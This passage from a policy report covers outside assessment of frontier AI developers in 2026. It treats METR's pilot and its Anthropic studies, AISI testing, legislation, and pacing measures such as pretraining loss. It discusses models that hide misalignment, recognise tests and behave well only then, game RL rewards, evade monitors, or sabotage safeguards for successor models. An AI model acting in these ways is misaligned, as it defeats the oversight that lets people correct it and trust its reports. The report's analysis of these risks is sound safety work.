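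A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before approving its information for publication. All four named companies stayed, but this option could distort future assessments. If the company with the worst safeguards withdrew and nobody disclosed it, the published results would make the industry look better.

METR acknowledges that it faced subtler pressure. Because it needs good relations with the companies, it was fairly selective about which redactions it contested and tried not to invite comparisons among companies. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These choices do not make the main conclusion wrong, and METR stands by it, but the report does not identify which of the four companies was most at risk.

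METR also warned that the conclusion would become outdated, because it expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It published the report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment period ended, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Three questions for later assessments

METR has since proposed how such assessments should work. METR recommends that developers and outside assessors produce evidence on three questions:

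- **Alignment**: what do the company's internal incidents reveal, and could training be hiding signs of worse misalignment?
- **Control**: could the company's agents do serious harm and get away with it?
- **Acceleration of research**: how much faster are capabilities growing because AI does part of the work?

The second half of the alignment question matters because training against bad behaviour may only teach a model to avoid detection. An assessor who just counted incidents could mistake that for an improvement.

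Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* why the proposal asks for evidence rather than an audit. An auditor compares a claim with a standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims on the subject are mostly too vague to confirm or refute. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thinks outside investigators should for now work like scientists by forming hypotheses and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, and independent scientists could judge whether the investigators did their job well.

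METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, applied this approach to the third question. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR neither requested nor received the unreleased models themselves. METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones because it knew when each model became available to most employees.

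The study also shows how much a private document can add to a public one. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In the unpublished version, which METR read, Anthropic expressed more doubt. Its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. "Less than 2" was a fair description of that number, but "about 2" would have shown readers more clearly how close the company was to its own threshold.

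In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader of the public report alone could hardly have reached the second conclusion.

Readers still can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted details that it said could help other developers speed up. Unlike in the pilot, METR had an explicit right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. But if the hidden details would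 help competitors speed up, publishing them could increase the risk that the study was meant to measure.

### Assessors inside the building

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between assessors' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. METR will publish its results, but Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. OpenAI has also begun a pilot of embedded assessment.

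An assessor inside the company can get same-day answers from engineers and notice problems that nobody thought to report, but this arrangement raises concerns about independence. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. However, it still depends on AI companies for large amounts of free computing and for permission to assess their internal models.

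Giving outside assessors access also gives attackers another way to reach a company's secrets. METR (2026) reported two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May someone probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security. Such risks give companies a legitimate reason to limit what assessors see, but companies can also use them as an excuse.

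### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, but British law does not require companies to give it their models before release. It can test open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without permission. If the developer of a closed model does not cooperate, AISI can use only the public version, like any other customer.

AISI can learn much more when the developer cooperates. Only the developer can provide a version with the filters switched off, and testers need that version early enough to influence the release. In its first test of Fable 5, AISI did not have enough time to finish the universal jailbreak it was working on.

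AISI depends on companies' goodwill but has still published unflattering results, including the universal jailbreaks it found and GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The greater danger is that a company declines to take part. Companies with good safeguards have the least to lose from letting AISI examine them, so under a voluntary system it may mostly examine those companies.

### Whether companies act on the findings

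An assessment reduces risk only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that this happens. It reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. It classified 211 of these as adverse findings that might point to a credible safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks, and 179 of those met its criteria for significant risk.

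For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had documented and explicitly linked to the finding. Such a response could be a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

The 86% may overstate the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a company may repair a flaw without announcing it or crediting whoever found it, and its lawyers may prefer this. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. We know that OpenAI corrected GPT-6.2 Astra within days of SecureBio's warning because SecureBio published the story.

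Even so, the sparse public record is itself a problem, because regulators and customers who read about a serious flaw usually can't find out whether it still exists, and evaluators can't learn which of their findings were useful. Belfer Center researchers contrast this with food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, where oversight bodies have formal procedures for access, response and follow-up.

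### Grades from public documents

Outsiders can also assess companies without asking them for access. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which independent experts grade companies. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition.

One area they grade is existential safety, meaning whether a company has a credible plan to keep control of AI that is at least as capable as people. In the index's Summer 2025 edition, no company scored above a D in this area, although several expected to build AGI within the decade.

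Such an index can cover companies that would never give METR access, and it needs no redactions. However, the graders rely mainly on what companies have made public. A company that has good safeguards but discloses little will do badly, while one that publishes a persuasive plan may do well before it has carried out any of it. Anyone grading Anthropic's August report from the public version, for example, would have read that the speed-up was below 2, but not that the company thought it might be above 2. The grades are best read as a measure of whether a company has explained how it will keep its systems safe. A low grade for existential safety is still informative, since a company with a convincing plan for controlling AGI would have good reasons to publish at least an outline of it.

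### What the laws require

Laws now in force or about to take effect mostly require companies to assess themselves and report on it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. They must also describe how they use outside assessors and send California summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't require an outsider to carry out any of these assessments.

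New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties on 1 January 2027, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois goes further with what the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to have replaced the best human researchers.

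The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their systemic risks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it commit to using independent evaluators as well as their own, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one.

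None of these rules specifies how to assess the risk of loss of control. One auditor might spend a week comparing a company's records with its published framework, while another might spend three weeks trying to defeat the company's monitors. Both could call the result an independent assessment, and the company would presumably prefer the first. If the framework contains vague phrases like "as appropriate", the first auditor may find nothing to object to. Legislators can't easily solve this by writing a method into law, because the methods are changing too fast and nobody has yet shown which ones work.

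### Staff, access and time

Outside assessment can keep pace with AI development only if there are enough assessors. METR's study of acceleration took about 27 person-weeks to cover one of the three questions at one company. If the other two questions take as much work and assessors repeat all three every quarter, assessing the four companies in the pilot would require about 29 full-time assessors, each working 46 weeks a year. Assessing the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* would require about 65. METR lists 27 technical staff, who also build benchmarks, test new models and investigate incidents.

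The main obstacle is probably finding assessors who understand frontier models well enough and are willing to give up any stake in the companies that build them. Funding is probably a smaller obstacle. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, and even at $500,000 per person, 65 assessors would cost about $33 million a year. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face pointed out in the EconoTimes report that access is of limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

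Coverage is uneven too. Of eleven assessments that METR published between March and November 2026, seven were about Anthropic alone and three about OpenAI. Only the pilot included Google or Meta. Outsiders know most about the companies that invited them to do assessments, so a lack of bad news about another company may just mean that no outsider has assessed it.

The time an assessment takes is easier to improve. The table shows how old the evidence was when METR published four of them.

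| Assessment | Date of the evidence or event | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies | Period ending 16 March | 19 May | 9 weeks |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July | 26 August | 5 weeks |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | Models of 15 July | 5 November | 16 weeks |
| Study of acceleration at Anthropic | Access ending 29 October | 5 November | 1 week |

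The third row includes the time Anthropic took to write its own report. By the time METR's review appeared, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and it announced Fable 5.2 four days later. METR was right to question the threshold, but its review described models that were two versions old.

The fourth row is more encouraging. METR was still receiving data a week before it published because its staff had been working with Anthropic throughout. Assessors who stay at a company can keep the same measures running and report what has changed with each new model, which should take much less than eleven weeks.

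Outside assessors can probably keep up with the present pace of releases at one or two cooperative companies, but not across the industry with their current staff and access. If research became several times faster, even assessors embedded in the companies would need AI to do much of their analysis. They would have to establish that they could trust that AI, which would probably be made by one of the companies they were assessing.

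## Proposals for closing the gap

Developers, like outside assessors, may need AI to keep up, and they want to hand much of their own safety research to it. Other proposals would slow the growth of capabilities, spread better methods among companies, or prepare the rest of society for AI systems that get past their safeguards.

### AI that does safety research

The case for automation is that AI could speed up safety research as much as it speeds up capabilities research, which would keep safety work from falling further behind. A company can also move AI workers between the two fields by changing their instructions, whereas human specialists take years to train.

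Some safety work is already suited to AI because the results are easy to check. An attempted sandbox escape or jailbreak either works or fails, so engineers can confirm a reported weakness by running the attack. They can do this, for example, when OpenAI's models report a weakness in their containment.

AI has done less well at research that takes judgment. Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reports early evidence from a test called InnovationEval that AI cannot yet do this. METR's task of designing new evaluations is closer to safety research, and even Claude Opus 5.5 is only borderline at it, so an expert still has to check its designs.

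The need for human checking limits how much AI can speed up safety research. Suppose a safety project takes ten weeks, six for programming and experiments and four for people to check the results and decide what they mean. AI that does the first part ten times as fast cuts the project to 4.6 weeks, a 2.2-fold speed-up. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't get it below four weeks. Capabilities researchers have less of this problem, because they can often see from a benchmark score whether a change helped.

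More output can also mean more mistakes. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 ways to make a model more honest, and 50 of them work. A test that passes 80% of the good methods and 5% of the bad ones would pass 40 good methods and about 48 bad ones, so more than half of the apparent successes would be useless. A second, independent test with the same pass rates would leave 32 good methods and about two bad ones. But if the model recognises both tests and behaves well during them, the second test would remove few of the bad methods.

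Besides making honest mistakes, a misaligned AI researcher could deliberately weaken the safeguards for its successors. People can plant known errors to see whether it reports them, or have another company's model review its work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) warns that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. It makes establishing the trustworthiness of AI supervisors a research priority, and suggests using non-agentic AI systems as safer guardrails for AI agents.

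Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that automation will be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he calls the companies' plans for it "nebulous" and does not expect anyone to work out within a year or two, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. A defender of automation could reply that today's AI only has to help make the next model trustworthy enough to continue the work, not solve the whole problem.

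Each handover is then another chance for an error to go unnoticed. If each one independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that ten all go well is about 60%. At ten weeks per release, ten handovers take less than two years. People could make each handover safer by checking more, but that takes time, which is the main argument for going slower.

### What to measure

Companies or governments that want to slow AI development need a way to measure how far it has progressed. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, and set their threshold at 10^26 operations.

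Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks compute has become a poor guide to model capabilities, and his paper *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) discusses what could replace it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, gives its figures. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms have contributed more to progress than larger training runs. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, although it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (RL).

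Anthropic has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, but this would help only temporarily. If algorithms became four times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years. Such progress would offset a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 20 months.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a different measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for pretraining loss. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss is

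−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. Using natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure in another form, e raised to the power of the loss.

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code that it kept out of the training data. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had a loss of 0.732. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

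*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach that range two and a half to four months after its November model. At the older rate, it would take 17 to 28 months. Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and he proposes that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, for example with a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

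Loss is useful as a measure because it saturates less easily than ordinary benchmarks and a company can measure it before RL begins. However, the sudden acceleration is less certain than it looks. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI used a small set of test data and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

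### Anthropic's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan answered by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, and agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. But a limit on loss misses everything a model learns in RL. The table compares the loss of four older OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
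|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a company could also make its loss look worse with almost no effect on sales. It might, for example, change the last part of its training schedule without harming the finished product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. The paper suggests that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out abilities the company has hidden.

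Companies also split text into pieces differently. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1.2 on an average word. If one splits the word into 1.2 pieces on average and the other into 1.6, their losses per piece are 1.0 and 0.75. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per piece would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. This is the easiest fault to fix. Testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of pieces, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a test set for every company.

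Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more RL on smaller models, which might be more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. In Anthropic's automated audit of four recent models, those with stronger pretraining showed less misaligned behaviour. Scores ranged from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better only because it recognised the audit as a test.

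Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that monitors can improve along with the models. That is plausible, but safety would then depend on monitors improving at least as fast as models' ability to evade them.

### How a pace could be set

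Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measure: capability scores after training is complete, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how companies divide their compute.

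A company could then set a limit for each measure and name the safety milestone it must reach before exceeding that limit. If crossing any one limit required the company to stop, it would have to game every measure to avoid stopping. This rule would also produce more false alarms and give the company more reason to dispute each alarm.

Another approach is to limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write a definition that companies can't easily get around. The boundary is blurry because some work, such as repairing a faulty RL environment, can make a model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit.

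Any limit on training can create an "overhang" of progress that a company has made but not yet used. If a limit lasts a year and algorithms double in efficiency every six months, the company can train with algorithms four times as efficient as soon as the limit ends. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss because it would gain time, but they would prefer one that also restricted research on pretraining algorithms.

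### Competitors, verification and antitrust

Anthropic has taken a first step on its own. When Dario Amodei announced the company's 14-day rule for new models, he also said that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

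Six weeks is still little more than half the time METR needed for its study of acceleration at Anthropic. The delay applies to pretraining, so by itself it doesn't stop the company from improving its existing models with RL. Anthropic already has an internal model from November that scores 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest released model.

How long a slowdown can last depends on who joins it. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which would probably require an agreement with China. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. If Lifland is right about the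 time needed, a slowdown by the United States alone would be too short. Even a few months would be enough for many of the tests and repairs that companies did in 2026.

Companies also have to believe that their rivals are complying. But the evidence of compliance is often what companies most want to hide, as in METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic. Embedded evaluators can see the confidential numbers and publish only whether the company has kept to its limit. Casper and Mindermann recommend research on hardware that would let companies, or even states, prove they are keeping a commitment without revealing trade secrets. Such hardware would be especially useful between countries that won't admit each other's inspectors.

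Antitrust law makes joint action harder because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be accused of restricting competition, even if their reason is safety. Companies can reduce this legal risk by adopting limits individually, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, but each company could then drop its limit on its own. A limit set by law would bind everyone and avoid most of the antitrust problem.

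The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a set of them at the White House on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Shared methods

The Singapore Consensus makes the less contentious proposal that competing AI developers share safety information. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it after a meeting in May 2026, including researchers from competing companies and from the United States and China. Casper and Mindermann compare the idea to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for customers. A company gives away little by telling its rivals how a sandbox failed, and it benefits if they avoid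 an accident that would damage the whole industry.

The priorities include several of the weak points in present methods:

- tests that still work when a model recognises them
- trials of biological uplift, with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk
- secure facilities in which outsiders can examine models
- safeguards for open-weight models that users can't easily remove
- measures of how far companies have automated AI research

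Some of this work is still basic science. Casper and Mindermann describe filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model. In October, AISI reported that filtering worked well and selectively on open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it, so it may not be reliable enough to depend on.

Closing other parts of the gap requires adoption more than research. A companion report lists ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving each agent as few privileges as possible, keeping records that others can audit, and being able to interrupt agents. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them.

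AISI has also turned from research to practice. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October, gives its view of the emerging challenges for organisations at the frontier. AISI is well placed to do this because it tests models from many developers and has had a serious incident of its own. But it cannot make companies follow its advice, and the Singapore Consensus is explicitly not a policy document. A law, an insurer or a large customer could require companies to follow such advice.

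Sharing a test can also make it less useful, because public questions can end up in training data and models may learn to recognise them. Assessors can avoid much of this by sharing the method and keeping the questions private. Agreeing on shared methods also takes time. Casper and Mindermann's report came out in July, two months after the meeting, and Anthropic released Fable 5 in between.

### Defences outside the AI system

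The Singapore Consensus of 2025 had three parts: assessing risk, building safer systems and controlling them. The 2026 version adds societal resilience as a fourth, because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Resilience means preparing people and institutions to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whichever AI system caused it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, think resilience matters more than controlling models. When someone asks a model to write a persuasive email, the request usually doesn't show whether they are selling shoes or stealing passwords, because the harmful part happens outside the model. But an email provider can see that the same message went to 10,000 strangers and links to a fake bank. They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies creates single points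 of failure, and that many defences would be worth having even if AI progress stalled.

This argument is strongest for open-weight and stolen models, where the developer's filters no longer protect anyone. The incidents of 2026 also give it some support, because an open-source maintainer and PyPI's security system limited the damage after the developer's or tester's own protections failed.

Software defences can improve quickly, but flaws must be repaired as well as found. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, or more than elevenfold. If a team that can repair 50 flaws a month went from receiving 40 reports a month to eleven times as many, its backlog would grow by 390 a month. AI can help write the repairs, but someone still has to test them and install them in hospitals and power stations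 without interrupting service. Casper and Mindermann therefore call for faster ways to deploy repairs as well as better tools for finding flaws.

Biological defences mostly take longer. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and Casper and Mindermann want this screening to be global, since an attacker can otherwise order from a company that doesn't screen. Biological surveillance, such as testing wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens, would help detect an attack that gets through. If infections double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means catching it at a sixteenth of the size. But early warning only helps if there are also tests, protective equipment and vaccines, which take longer to produce than software.

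Resilience is weakest against loss of control inside an AI company. Wastewater testing, for example, won't reveal that a model has put a hidden flaw into its successor. Good security outside the company might still slow down an escaped agent by leaving it fewer computers to break into. The slow spread of AI that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would also give society more time to build defences, but attackers could use AI against hospitals that haven't adopted it yet.

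### Timing and dependence

The proposals differ most in what has to happen before they work.

| Proposal | Earliest useful effect | Depends on | Main failure left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Now, where a program can check the result | AI researchers that people can check or trust | Errors that neither people nor AI reviewers recognise |
| Slower development | Weeks for one company, probably years for an international agreement | Rivals, outside auditors and a measure that is hard to game | Misuse of models that already exist |
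| Shared methods | Weeks for known practices, unknown for new science | Companies having a reason to adopt them | Dangers for which no reliable method exists |
| Defences outside AI | Days or weeks for a software repair, years for new vaccine factories | Public money and the many organisations that must act | Misaligned models inside AI companies |

If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will replace the best human researchers in 2027, vaccine factories and international treaties that nobody has started on will mostly arrive too late. Isolated test machines, working shutdown systems and faster software repairs could still be ready in time. If the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right about 2050, the slower measures become some of the most valuable, and a six-week delay would hardly matter.

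The proposals can also support or conflict with one another. Slower development helps much more if people use the time for safety research, and automated research is safer if they have time to check it. But if a company moves its best AI model to safety research during the 14 days when Amodei's rule keeps the model off capabilities research, the company gets more safety work done but also gives an incompletely tested model access to its safeguards. It could avoid this by using an older, better-tested model for the most important work, though that work would go more slowly.
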